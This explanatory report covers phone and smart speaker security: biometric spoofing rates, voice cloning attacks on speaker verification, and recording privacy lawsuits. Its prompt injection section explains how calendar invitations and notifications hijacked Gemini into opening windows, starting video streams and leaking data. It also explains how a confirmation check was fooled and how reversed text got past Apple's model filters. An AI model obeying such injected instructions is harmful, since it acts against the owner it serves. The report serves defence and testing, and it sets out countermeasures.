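| Failed tries before the phone must demand a PIN or stronger check | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Success within that number of tries | 77% | 49% | 66% |
| Use by apps | Can approve payments | Can confirm identity, but can't unlock an app's secret keys | None |

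The success rows are calculated as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one try works and n is the number of tries. If p is 7%, the chance that five tries all fail is 0.93⁵, or about 0.70, so the chance that at least one works is about 30%.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real ones aren't. If a photo always worked for 7 owners in 100 and never for the rest, five tries would still succeed only 7% of the time. The true rate for any one phone probably lies between 7% and the formula's result. Even so, allowing 20 failures weakens Class 3 considerably. Manufacturers can choose a lower limit, and Android strongly recommends a pause of at least 30 seconds after five failures.

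The 7% is also an average. Android allows any single type of copy to succeed up to 40% of the time, even in Class 3, and only recommends keeping each type within 7%. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that critics wanted a limit nearer 1% for a lock described as strong. At 1%, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 5% of the time.

The important difference for payments is that only a Class 3 biometric can release the secret keys that apps keep in Android's keystore. According to Biometric Update, Google said in 2023 that contactless payments above £45 needed Class 3, which implies that smaller ones could go through with a weaker unlock.

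A phone can fail the photo test and still comply with Android's rules. At the Class 1 limit, a photo would unlock the phone within three independent tries about two-thirds of the time. Fairphone told Which? that its face unlock is Class 1 and that Android blocks it from financial apps. This restriction protects the bank account, but a thief who unlocked the phone could still read messages or use the owner's email to reset other passwords.

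The reliability of a manufacturer's spoof figure depends partly on how many attempts it is based on. Android's minimum is ten people with ten attempts each. Seven unlocks in those 100 attempts would be consistent with a true rate from 3% to 14%, and with a wider range if the copies work on some people more than others. The copies must also be good enough to pass with the liveness check switched off, because otherwise a failed attempt only shows that the copy was bad.

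### Why assistants don't treat a voice as a lock

Google once let people unlock Android phones by voice but later withdrew the feature. Android Authority noted that Google had warned in a pop-up that a similar voice or a recording could open the phone. Google still uses Voice Match to choose whose personal results, such as calendar entries, to read out. It treats any voice it doesn't recognise as a guest. If nobody in the home has linked a voice and the person who set up the speaker allowed personal results, anyone can ask for them.

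When an assistant recognises a voice only to personalise its answers, the threshold can be lenient because mistakes do little harm. A false rejection means the user has to repeat a question, and a false acceptance may reveal a dentist's appointment. The same check becomes dangerous when a product uses it to open a door. Elsayed (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems*, writes that many assistants lack robust speaker verification, which is why replayed recordings remain a common threat.

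With voice cloning, an attacker doesn't need a recording of the target saying the right words. Current tools can imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech, according to *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). The survey by Kamel and colleagues describes a 2015 experiment in which speaker verification accepted 80% to 90% of cloned samples, while people spotted the fakes only about half the time. In a 2026 study covered by the same survey, the best cloning tool passed up to 82.7% of the time, even against systems tuned for high security. That study mostly tested audio files rather than sound in a room. The attack through table tops described earlier is better evidence about real devices because it woke six phones with cloned voices.

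Adversarial audio can also fool a speaker model by making small changes to one person's speech so that it matches another's template. These attacks often succeed more than 95% of the time when the attacker has the model and submits files directly, but they work less well when played aloud. The success rate of one attack fell from 98% to 50%. Cloned speech is the more practical threat because it needs no access to the model and works better through a loudspeaker, although playback can also strengthen the traces used to detect fake speech.

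### What SMIA shows about fake-speech detectors

Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, combined voice cloning with alterations to the quietest parts of the sound, where listeners notice little. They submitted each version to the voice-authentication system and used its response to choose the next alteration. An attacker would need about ten seconds of the victim's speech and no knowledge of the system's internals.

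The researchers tested the attack against pairs of models, one checking the speaker and one detecting fake speech, and it had to pass both. On a standard collection of spoofed speech, it succeeded between 30% and 97% of the time, depending on the pair. The 82% in the abstract is for the detector that was hardest to fool, combined with one of the two speaker models. The success rate was 30% when the same detector was combined with the other speaker model. Microsoft's commercial speaker-verification service, tested without a separate detector, accepted 98% of attack attempts.

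Each of those successes could take up to 300 submissions, 100 for each of three kinds of alteration. A lock that stops after five failures would block most of that search, unless the attacker had practised on a copy of the model. The study did not test a phone or a smart speaker. Its over-the-air test was a simulation with results reported only for the speaker models, so it doesn't show whether the altered sound would still fool a detector after playback. According to the survey, which shares several authors with the attack paper, compression or a telephone line may strip out the alterations.

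### What the countermeasures add

A liveness check is useful even when it is imperfect, because an attacker must fool both it and the recognition model at once. Android strongly recommends one for every biometric but doesn't require it. For voices, some phone-based methods detect the bursts of breath from a mouth close to the microphone, but this signal fades across a room. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) proposes a liveness detector for smart speakers, which have several microphones whose signals can be compared.

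Limits on the number of attempts are easy to add and work well against any attack that needs many tries, but they help much less against a photo that is accepted on the first try.

A phone with face unlock is no more secure than its passcode. An iPhone requires the passcode after five failed matches, after a restart and after 48 hours without an unlock, and always for erasing the phone or changing passcode settings. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* sensibly points out that people will tolerate a longer passcode if they seldom have to type it. But a thief who watches the owner type it can unlock the phone without having to fool Face ID.

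Apple's Stolen Device Protection, introduced in 2024, deals with that thief. When the phone is away from familiar places, some actions require a face or fingerprint scan with no passcode alternative, and changing the Apple Account password also requires an hour's wait and a second scan. The delay gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost. The feature doesn't stop the thief from reading what is already on an unlocked phone.

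### Matching the key to the harm

It is safest to assume that an attacker already has a photograph of the owner and ten seconds of their speech, since many people have published both. Whether a face or voice is safe as a key then depends on what the attacker could do if the device accepted either one, and whether the owner could undo it.

| Harm from a wrong unlock | Example | Weakest acceptable key |
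|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Playing music, setting a timer | None |
| Minor loss of privacy | Hearing today's appointments | A voice profile, if the household accepts the risk |
| Serious loss of privacy | Reading messages or photos | A Class 3 biometric, Face ID, or a long passcode |
| Loss of money or physical safety | Paying, opening the front door | The same, with a fresh check for each action |
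| Loss of the account itself | Changing the account password or recovery details | A strong biometric, a delay and a second check |

When one unlock opens several things, it needs to be secure enough for the one whose misuse would do the most harm. A Class 1 face lock may be tolerable on a tablet used only for recipes, but not on a phone whose email can reset the owner's bank password.

Owners can test face unlock by holding a printed photograph of their face up to their phone. If the phone unlocks even once, that is reason enough to turn face unlock off and use a fingerprint or a long PIN. Ten failed attempts are only mildly reassuring, because the photograph's true success rate could still be as high as 28%.

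## Limiting what an assistant can do when it reads text from strangers

Face and voice checks verify who is using the phone, but they do not stop the attacks below, because the owner is the one using it. The owner unlocks the phone and asks the assistant an ordinary question, such as what is on the calendar this week. The assistant then carries out an instruction that someone else wrote into one of the calendar entries.

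Prompt injection works because the model receives the owner's request and the fetched text as one stream. A conventional calendar app only displays a meeting's title, but a language model has to interpret the title to summarise it, so the wording can affect what the model does next. Developers can label the fetched text, but the labels are also text, so an attacker can imitate them.

Anyone who has the owner's phone number or email address can add to the text an assistant reads. How much harm this does depends on what else the assistant can reach. According to Crosley, in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, an Apple security engineer told developers in 2026 that users are in most danger when an assistant can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The engineer credited the list to the programmer Simon Willison. The list fits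 data theft well, but to open a smart lock, an attacker needs only an assistant that reads the attacker's text and can unlock the door.

Willison wrote in March 2025 that prompt injection against personal assistants was as much an open problem as when he warned about it in November 2023. Google has since added several defences to Gemini, but Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, still describes prompt injection as a problem that nobody can solve once and for all.

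Smart speakers had an earlier form of the problem in third-party voice apps, which Amazon calls skills. When someone opened a skill, the speaker read out an outside developer's words in its usual voice. In 2019 the German security company SRLabs got such apps approved for Alexa and Google Home, then changed them to pretend to close, stay silent for a while and ask for the user's password. Listeners could not easily tell that the request came from the app's developer. Google closed its platform for these apps in 2023. Prompt injection needs no approved app, and the stranger's words can affect what the assistant does as well as what it reads out.

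### Calendar invitations and Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts to attack Google's Gemini assistants. Gemini used a central model, the orchestrator, to plan each task and pass parts of it to agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. The researchers sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent fetched the title and passed it to the orchestrator.

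Google had already tried to contain attacks like this by letting only the orchestrator start agents and by keeping each agent's working text private. But the calendar agent's answer still went to the orchestrator, and it included the attacker's instructions. Those instructions, written in the title, were for Gemini to wait until the user next said something polite, such as "thanks", before acting. Gemini therefore acted in a turn that the user had started, after the calendar request was finished.

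In this way the researchers opened a window, switched on a boiler and the lights, and deleted a calendar event. On Android they also made Gemini start a Zoom call that showed the user's camera, and open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location. Another attack sent the titles of six meetings to a server they controlled. The attacker needed an email address and a laptop, but did not need to know the model's parameters.

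The paper does not itself demonstrate all 14 scenarios listed as demonstrated in its abstract. It relies on an earlier demonstration by another researcher, Johann Rehberger, for planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory. It also describes how the email theft could be used to spread a worm through the victim's contacts, but does not test this.

The paper's best-known figure, 73%, is the share of threats that the researchers rated as high risk or worse, not an attack success rate, which the paper doesn't report. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) have such a rating. The 73% fits 11 out of 15, so the researchers probably counted the Zoom attack twice, once for delivery by invitation and once for delivery by email.

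The researchers rated each attack by its likely damage and by six factors, scored from 0 to 3, that describe how easy it is to carry out. For most of the attacks the six scores add up to 15, an average of 2.5, which they class as "very likely". They then assumed that Google had deployed a full set of defences, so that an attacker would need months of work, a cluster of graphics processors and inside knowledge. This lowered the total to 7 and the average to 1.17. Since "unlikely" ends at 1.2, one more point on any factor would have raised the six worst remaining threats from medium back to high. The lower ratings therefore depend on an untested guess about attackers.

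The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In its published reply, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent videos of the attacks. By June 2025, Google had strengthened Gemini's defences so that it asked for confirmation before more kinds of action, removed suspicious links, and used classifiers to look for malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks and variations of them, and reported that the defences worked.

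### Notifications and a "yes" to the wrong question

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, then looked for a way around those defences. His company, the security firm SafeBreach, published the result in June 2026 as *Gemini's Secret Affair*. On Android, Gemini could read out the phone's notifications, including those from WhatsApp, Slack and text messages, so anyone who could make a notification appear could feed text to the model.

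Yair focused on Gemini's voice mode. People tend to have notifications read aloud when their hands are busy, such as while driving, so they are unlikely to look at the screen. Gemini also reopened the microphone after asking a question, which gave the attacker a user's reply to exploit.

The simplest attack made Gemini report a message that nobody had sent. The attacker didn't need to know any of the user's contacts, because Gemini could take a real contact's name from the other notifications and present that person as the sender. A driver might then hear what seemed to be a request from their manager to upload a document. A confirmation screen would not help, because the attack involves no tool call.

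Making Gemini act was harder. Yair hid an instruction telling Gemini to open a window when the user next said "yes" or "thanks", and Gemini refused every time. But the window did open if Gemini had just asked whether to open it and the user said yes. Yair inferred that the safeguard compared the user's last words with Gemini's last output and allowed the action if the two fitted together. Google has not published how the check worked.

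Such a check can fail because the user may not take in everything Gemini outputs. In one version of the attack, Gemini asked about the window in a language the user didn't speak, then asked a harmless question in English. In the other, the question about the window appeared on the screen as text that the speech software did not read aloud. In both cases the user answered the question they had understood, and the safeguard counted the answer as permission to open the window. SafeBreach calls this Fake Context Alignment.

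Yair used this method to open windows and start a Zoom video stream. He also got Gemini to store a false name for the user and schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages. Stored memories belong to the user's Google account, so SafeBreach warns that a notification on a phone could affect Gemini on the same person's tablet or speaker.

For the Zoom stream, Yair also had to get past a check on web addresses. Gemini checked the address it was given, but the site at that address then forwarded the phone to Zoom. The demonstration simulated a trusted forwarding site by changing the test phone's settings. A real attacker would need control of a site with a clean record. SafeBreach showed that the defences had a gap, but it gives no success rates for its working attacks, so its results don't show how reliably an attacker could use that gap.

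SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone has used the technique outside research. A classifier is a useful repair because it can block these instructions before the model reads them, usually without an update on the phone, but it doesn't by itself stop a "yes" from counting as the answer to a question the user never heard. SafeBreach similarly criticises the whole design, in which one model handles both the system's instructions and the conversation with the user.

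### RSAC's test of Apple's on-device model

RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, tested the on-phone language model that app developers can call through Apple's software. It did not test Siri. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* covers a hypothetical app that summarises emails or web pages when an attacker controls part of the text.

To make the model abandon the app's task, RSAC used Neural Exec, a method in which a computer searches for strings of apparent gibberish that make a model follow an instruction placed between them. Once found, the same strings work with different instructions and in the middle of other people's text.

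The attacker also had to get past filters that check the model's input and output. RSAC wrote the forbidden sentence backwards and added a Unicode control character, normally used for languages such as Arabic, that makes a screen display text from right to left. The filters processed reversed letters, while the user would see a normal sentence. The zero-width characters that changed the labels of Apple's message filter exploit a similar difference between the text a program processes and the text a person sees.

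In each of 100 trials, RSAC combined a random app task, a random paragraph from Wikipedia and a sentence that Apple's filters should have blocked. The attack made the model produce the forbidden sentence in 76 trials (95% interval 67% to 83%). The trials didn't use a real app, private data or tool calls, so the 76% doesn't measure how often an attacker could steal something.

RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* suggests that an attacker might reach health data or family videos through apps that use the model. RSAC did not demonstrate this, and it would depend on what each app allows the model to do. RSAC also estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using apps exposed to the attack. It based the estimate on the number of App Store reviews and an assumption that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one, which alone accounts for a tenfold range.

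RSAC reported the method to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. RSAC had seen no attackers using the method. Apple has since introduced new on-device models, so a team building on them should repeat the test rather than rely on the old rate.

### Siri, Gemini, Alexa+ and agents that use the screen

The new Siri can read more than the old one because it searches the owner's apps by default (Engadget, *Siri can index more of your personal data*). Apple has also merged Siri with Spotlight, so a user who pulls down the search bar to find an app now also invokes Siri (Klosowski, 2026, *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*).

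Apple limits Siri partly by asking the user to confirm risky actions. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on its developer forum, describes these confirmations and a setting that requires the phone to be unlocked. Siri applies both based on its own assessment of the risk, and developers can also require them for particular actions. Developers should do so for actions that operate a lock or make a payment, rather than rely on Siri's assessment. NowSecure's *What AppSec teams need to know about App Intents* (2026) advises companies to list every action they have made available to Siri and review its checks. The advice is sound, though NowSecure sells app-security testing.

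In October 2026, iOS 27.2 added a list of apps that the owner can exclude from Siri. BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access* reports that Siri can now remember past conversations. SafeBreach's planted memories are a reason to test this memory feature early, because text from a hostile message might stay in Siri's record after the owner has forgotten the message. None of the three research teams tested Siri AI.

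Gemini has the longest public record of attacks and fixes. Gavish describes how Google collects newly found attacks, generates variations of them, retrains its classifiers and then simulates attacks with each defence on and off. Google reports that success rates have fallen but publishes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks still work.

Amazon's Alexa+ can also work with emails and calendars that users share with it and control devices in the home. The three teams did not test it either. Alexa's spoken code for unlocking doors is a useful barrier, as long as the code never appears in a message or note the assistant can read.

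Some agents operate the phone by looking at the screen and tapping, as a person would. ByteDance's Doubao assistant did this on a ZTE phone that went on sale in December 2025. Such an agent can use apps that weren't built to support it, but everything on the screen becomes input, including product reviews, advertisements and message banners that appear during a task. The developer also has no declared function to attach a confirmation to, and the app may be unable to tell the agent's tap on "Pay" from the owner's. A face or fingerprint check at the moment of payment still works, because the agent can't supply either. Siri can also read the screen, but it normally acts through functions that developers have declared, where Apple and the developer can add checks.

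### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best public evidence of real prompt injection attempts comes from web pages. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for typical injection phrases. Gemini then sorted the matches, and people reviewed the results. Most of the suspicious text was in articles and research papers about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and a few instructions to steal data or delete files. Google judged the malicious attempts to be crude and mostly the work of individuals experimenting.

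The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own examples from live pages in the same week.

The web scan provides little evidence about the attacks on Gemini, because Common Crawl doesn't contain private messages, emails or invitations. The scan would miss a targeted attack on one household, and the victim might think a window had opened because of a fault. Large-scale attacks on phone assistants were probably not yet common in early 2026, but the evidence can't rule out small ones.

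### One message, five defences

Suppose a stranger sends a text that tells the assistant to unlock the front door. The owner's assistant controls the lock, and the owner asks it, "Read me my new messages." The stranger has sent the same text to 10,000 people with the same set-up.

A content classifier checks the message before the assistant's main model receives it. If it catches 95% of malicious messages, 500 out of 10,000 get through. The stranger can also try again with different wording. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions passes. Gemini tells users when it has left out suspicious content, and Google invites them to report mistakes. Blocking harmless content is the classifier's main drawback, and Google's web scan suggests that a newsletter about prompt injection could easily be blocked by mistake.

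Training can teach the model to ignore instructions in fetched text. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers used an automated system to generate attacks on Gemini 2.5, trained the model to carry on with the user's request, and then repeated the process. If the trained model obeys one in ten of the 500 remaining messages, 50 doors open. The number could be higher, because wording unusual enough to pass the classifier may also be unfamiliar to the model. Training has little effect on daily use, though the model may become less likely to follow instructions in a message when the owner wants it to.

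A different approach separates untrusted text from the part of the assistant that acts. One model receives only the owner's request and writes a plan, while a second model reads the message but can't call any tools. Ordinary code carries out the plan. For "Read me my new messages", the plan's only step is to read the text aloud. The owner hears a strange sentence about the door, but none of the 10,000 phones sends a command to the lock.

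The separation has to be strict. Gemini's agents already worked from separate text in 2025, but the attack still succeeded because the calendar agent returned its answer to the orchestrator as free text. The second model should return to the part that plans only a fixed kind of answer, such as a date, a name from the contacts list, or a yes or no.

The request from the first section, "Read me Maya's message, and if she's outside, let her in", is harder because the owner has made opening the door depend on the message. Under strict separation, the second model answers yes or no to whether Maya is outside. An injected instruction might turn a no into a yes, but it can't choose a different door or send the owner's emails to somebody. Someone holding Maya's phone can get the same yes by writing "I'm outside", an ordinary lie that contains nothing for a classifier to detect.

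Narrow permissions remove an action or restrict when the assistant can take it. If the owner has never connected the lock to the assistant, the message cannot open it. A less drastic rule stops the assistant from operating the lock once a stranger's text has entered the conversation. The rule must apply until the conversation ends, because the attack on Gemini took effect in a later turn. It should also cover anything the assistant saves to memory from that conversation. The owner can start a new conversation to use the lock, but this small nuisance will come up every day.

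Excluding Messages from Siri would also block this attack by keeping a stranger's message from reaching Siri. But Siri could then no longer find or read the owner's messages, which may be the main reason for using it. Removing Siri's access to the lock is usually a smaller loss for the owner.

An assistant can ask the owner to confirm before it unlocks a door, but SafeBreach's attack shows why a spoken "yes" is weak consent. The phone's own software should write the question from the command that is about to run, so that the screen shows "Unlock the front door?" regardless of the model's output. A face or passcode check should follow. A speaker without a screen could read out a fixed sentence and require the owner to repeat the action, because a bare "yes" may be the answer to a different question. Sound alone is still a poor way to authorize unlocking a door, as earlier sections explained.

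Owners who see too many prompts approve them without reading, so the assistant should ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, and a way to reverse an action afterwards. Both measures work for a lamp but not for a door whose owner is driving, and a sent email cannot be recovered.

| Defence | A stranger's text tells the assistant to unlock the door | The owner wants Maya let in if her message says she is outside | What the user pays |
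|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Usually blocked; new wording may pass | Passes a plain lie | Some genuine messages go missing |
| Training the model | Usually ignored; no guarantee | Accepts a plain lie | Occasional refusal of instructions the owner wants followed |
| Separating text from actions | The lock receives no command | A lie can open this door but start nothing else | Open-ended requests such as "do what the plumber asks" fail or need extra steps |
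| Narrow permissions | Nothing happens | The request fails | Less convenience |
| Confirmation that names the action | The owner sees an unexpected question and can refuse | The owner can check who is there first | An extra step; hands-free use suffers |

The measures in the first two rows make an attack less likely to work, while the other three limit what a successful attack can do. Crosley describes Apple's guidance as using fixed rules for the baseline and the model's judgment as reinforcement. This seems the right order for anything that opens a door or sends data out, because even a 0.5% failure rate leaves 50 open doors in the example, and a stranger can keep trying with little effort.

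Fixed rules can't help when the assistant only reads a false message aloud. A classifier is more useful there, and so is having ordinary software announce the sender's name from the notification before the model's summary. A stranger then can't pass off a text as coming from the owner's manager, although the summary may still be misleading.

### Checks for an assistant that reads messages

Apple's conference session *Secure your app*, which Crosley describes, includes threat modelling and names data theft and unintended actions as the risks to look for. A team can begin by listing every source of text the assistant reads and every action it can start. Each pairing of a stranger's text with a harmful action needs a rule.

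The team should then test the rules on its own accounts, using a harmless action such as switching on a lamp.

1. Send the instruction through every source, including message notifications, email subjects, calendar titles, file names and text on the screen. The assistant fails if the lamp comes on without the owner asking for it. Record the commands that reach the lamp as well as what the assistant says.
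2. Continue each conversation for several turns and answer with "thanks", "yes" and "OK". A test that stops after the first answer would have missed the delayed attacks on Gemini.
3. Repeat the test by voice with the screen covered, and include questions in a language the tester doesn't speak. The assistant fails if it acts on a question that the tester couldn't hear or understand.
4. Start a new conversation, then look through saved memories and scheduled tasks on the phone and on a second device with the same account. Anything that came from the test message is a failure.
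5. Send a few hundred ordinary messages, among them a newsletter about prompt injection and a friend's request to turn on the lights. Count how many the assistant hides or garbles, and how many confirmations it asks for in a normal day.

Users can make attacks through calendar invitations harder by changing who may add events. Google Calendar can show invitations only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues note Google's warning that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. They also point out that the setting does nothing against a former partner or a colleague, who may have more reason than a stranger to open the window.

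## Tracing what an assistant records and who receives it

A hijacked assistant may send its owner's data to a stranger, but an assistant that works as intended also sends data to its manufacturer, including some speech that nobody addressed to the device. An assessor can follow one recording from the microphone to its deletion and find out who can hear or read it at each stage.

### From the microphone to the archive

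A voice device has to listen continuously to detect its wake word. It keeps the latest sound in a rolling buffer, a small area of memory where new sound overwrites the oldest, so most sound is gone within moments. At 16,000 values a second and two bytes per value, two seconds of sound take up 64 kilobytes. When the device detects its wake word, it passes on some of the sound already in the buffer along with the request.

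*Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit over recordings made in people's homes, provides a good public account of what Alexa records and who receives it. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Robert Lasnik wrote that the recordings include a fraction of a second of audio from before the wake word. The Amazon help pages he cited had mentioned "a few seconds" since 2014, and a cautious buyer should assume the longer figure. Engadget's *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening* correctly describes the wake word as what starts a recording, but it leaves out this earlier audio.

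Amazon saves the recording of a request and also creates a written transcript, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Deleting the recording may therefore leave the transcript in place. Judge Lasnik assumed, for his ruling, that Amazon had kept transcripts after customers asked it to delete the audio. In a separate case, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon deleted files from some databases while keeping them in others.

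*Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026) audited Google Home, Alexa and Siri and found that Amazon keeps Alexa recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default. The owner can choose to keep recordings for three or 18 months, or not at all. Turning off Alexa's voice history could take up to 36 hours to have an effect, so changing the setting just before a private conversation may be too late. Makers of other products that use Alexa, such as televisions and robot vacuum cleaners, may still have the history after Amazon deletes its copy.

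Amazon's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" option processed audio on the device, but only on three Echo models, in the United States and in English. Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025 because its new generative features needed the cloud, and said less than 0.03% of customers used it, according to KATC's *Amazon ends option to prevent share of recordings*. It moved those customers to "Don't save recordings". Engadget's *Amazon is getting rid of the option for Echo devices to process* quotes Amazon's email, which promised to delete recordings after processing them in the cloud. These customers must now trust Amazon to delete their recordings, whereas their audio previously stayed on the device, though the change is no evidence that Amazon breaks its promise.

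### How often a device records by mistake

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Lea Schönherr and colleagues played television programmes, news and other recordings to 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers and reported hundreds of sounds that woke a device by mistake. They also searched a pronouncing dictionary for likely triggers, using a weighted Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest total weight of the changes needed to turn one string of speech sounds into another, where each addition, removal or replacement of a sound has its own weight.

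"A city", with the first word pronounced "ay", becomes "Hey Siri" when an "h" is added and the quick "t" is replaced with an "r". If a missing "h" barely affects a detector (weight 0.2) and the detector often confuses the other two sounds (weight 0.5), the distance between the phrases is 0.7. "A kitty" also needs its "k" replaced with an "s". If that change has a weight of 1, the distance is 1.7, so "a city" is the likelier trigger. These weights are made up, but a manufacturer can use the same calculation to find phrases to test without waiting for complaints.

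A list of triggers doesn't show how often false activations happen in a home, and manufacturers have changed their detectors since 2020. The Alexa ruling has more useful numbers. The plaintiffs cited evidence of one to three false activations per device per month, and hundreds of millions in total. According to a footnote, each device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, roughly once a second, and makes about one mistake per million decisions, which comes to about 2.4 false activations a month. Lasnik also cited a rate of about one false activation in every 100 recordings. These figures are consistent if a device makes 100 to 300 recordings a month, which seems plausible for a household. They come from evidence in a pre-trial ruling and have not been tested at trial.

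An average also hides large differences between homes. Lasnik pointed out that someone who lives with a person named Alexa, or who drives a Lexus, might accidentally wake the device every day. Amazon described false activations internally as "exceedingly rare" but decided against calling them "very rare" in public, because most people would eventually experience one.

*Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) reports a much larger percentage in its test of a filter for unintended speech. Human annotators classed 1,309 of the 3,667 test interactions (36%) as unintentional. Test sets often contain far more mistakes than ordinary use, so the 36% can't be used to estimate the rate in people's homes.

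The filter itself raises a privacy problem. It runs after speech recognition and suppresses the assistant's response when it classes the speech as unintentional. This spares the owner an interruption, but it also removes the usual sign that the device has recorded something. By the time the filter acts, the recogniser has transcribed the words and, if it runs in the cloud, the audio has left the home. A manufacturer that adopts such a filter should still list the suppressed recordings in the owner's history.

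Owners can count false activations by comparing that history with what they remember asking. If false activations happen at random at an average rate r, the chance of seeing none in time t is:

P(none) = exp(−r × t)

If false activations occur at an average rate r, the chance of seeing none in time t falls to 5% when r × t is about 3. A month without a false activation is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to three a month, the top of the range in the Alexa evidence. Three months without one lower that limit to one a month. Leaving a television on near the device makes the test more demanding and quicker.

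### Who hears the clips

Companies have paid people to listen to some recordings and correct the recogniser's mistakes. Google said in 2019 that its reviewers heard about 0.2% of audio clips. With one false activation a day, the expected number of accidental clips that people review is:

365 × 0.002 = 0.73 per device per year

If reviewers pick clips at random, about half of all such devices would have at least one accidental clip reviewed in a year. At two false activations a month, the expected number of reviewed clips per device falls to 24 × 0.002 = 0.048 a year, or one every 21 years. The risk to one household is small, but across 100 million devices that is 4.8 million clips a year. A company that sends reviewers the clips that are hardest for its software to transcribe would probably select more accidental recordings than random selection would.

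Human review of voice assistant recordings became widely known in 2019. Whistleblower reports that Apple paid contractors to listen to accidental Siri recordings led to a lawsuit, according to Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, an account by one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Since at least 2019, Amazon has told customers on its help pages that people review an "extremely small sample" of Alexa requests. In the *Garner* lawsuit, Amazon presented undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed the plaintiffs' accidental recordings.

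Manufacturers also use recordings to train their models. Lasnik found that Amazon had clearly told customers it would keep Alexa data and use it to improve its services, without limiting that use to Alexa. Rules for children's data are stricter. The FTC announced that the order against Amazon in the children's case would bar the company from training algorithms on recordings and location data it had to delete.

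Using ordinary requests to an assistant to choose advertisements can be lawful if the company's policies allow it, and in 2023 a Washington court dismissed a claim against Amazon over this practice. People suing Apple and Google made a more alarming allegation, that the companies recorded private conversations by mistake and then used them to target advertisements. The settlements didn't prove this.

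### What the lawsuits did and did not establish

| Case | Complaint | Outcome | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, *Lopez v. Apple* | Siri recorded private conversations without its wake word; Apple shared them with contractors, and data with advertisers | $95 million settlement; payments began in January 2026 | Any use of recordings for advertising; Apple admitted no wrongdoing |
| Google Assistant, *Kumandan v. Google* | Devices recorded conversations by mistake and Google sent some to outside reviewers | $68 million settlement, with final approval on 13 October 2026 | The same; Google denied wrongdoing |
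| Alexa and children, US government | Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely and failed to honour some deletion requests | $25 million civil penalty and a permanent court order, 2023 | Secret listening, which was not the complaint |
| Alexa and households, *Garner v. Amazon* | Amazon hid how it collected, used and kept accidental recordings | Consumer-protection claim dismissed in March 2026; some wiretap claims continue | Whether the recordings broke wiretap law |

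The Siri order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) is dated 22 September 2025, although Lowey dates the final approval to 16 October. The settlement covers people in the United States whose private communications Apple obtained through an unintended activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Courthouse News reported a possible $20 per device for up to five devices in *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). Payments began on 23 January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *$95M Payout*, and 9to5Mac put them at about $8.02 per device.

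The plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated that Apple might owe about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial, according to Fortune (2025). The settlement is about 6% of that. The amount is poor evidence of what Apple did, because a low settlement could mean either a weak case or a strong one that would have taken years to win.

Google's settlement also covers alarm features. According to The National Law Review's *Hey Google, That'll Be 68 Million!*, the plaintiffs alleged that sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm could start a recording. The article puts the settlement at 15% to 57% of what buyers of Google's devices might have won at trial, but this compares the whole $68 million, before fees, with the buyers' damages alone. After $22.7 million for the lawyers and $1 million in expenses, the remaining $44.3 million is 10% to 37% of the same estimate. The buyers' share is smaller still, because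 the fund also pays household members whose conversations a device recorded by mistake. Thubron's *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit* reports that Google presented the deal as a way to avoid a long legal fight.

The children's case is stronger evidence about deletion than about eavesdropping. The government alleged that Amazon told parents they could delete recordings, but sometimes failed to delete them all and didn't tell the parents. The court's order requires Amazon to delete a child's profile after 18 months without use unless a parent asks to keep it. The order is binding, but Amazon agreed to it, so no judge or jury decided whether the allegations were true.

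In *Garner*, most of the consumer claim failed because Amazon had disclosed the practices. Lasnik assumed that some disclosures about accidental recordings and deletion had been misleading, but none of the plaintiffs had tried to delete a recording or offered evidence that they had read the disclosures. In *Amazon Fights Revival Of Class Claim In Alexa Recording Suit*, Adlin (2026) reported that in May Amazon was opposing an attempt to revive the claim.

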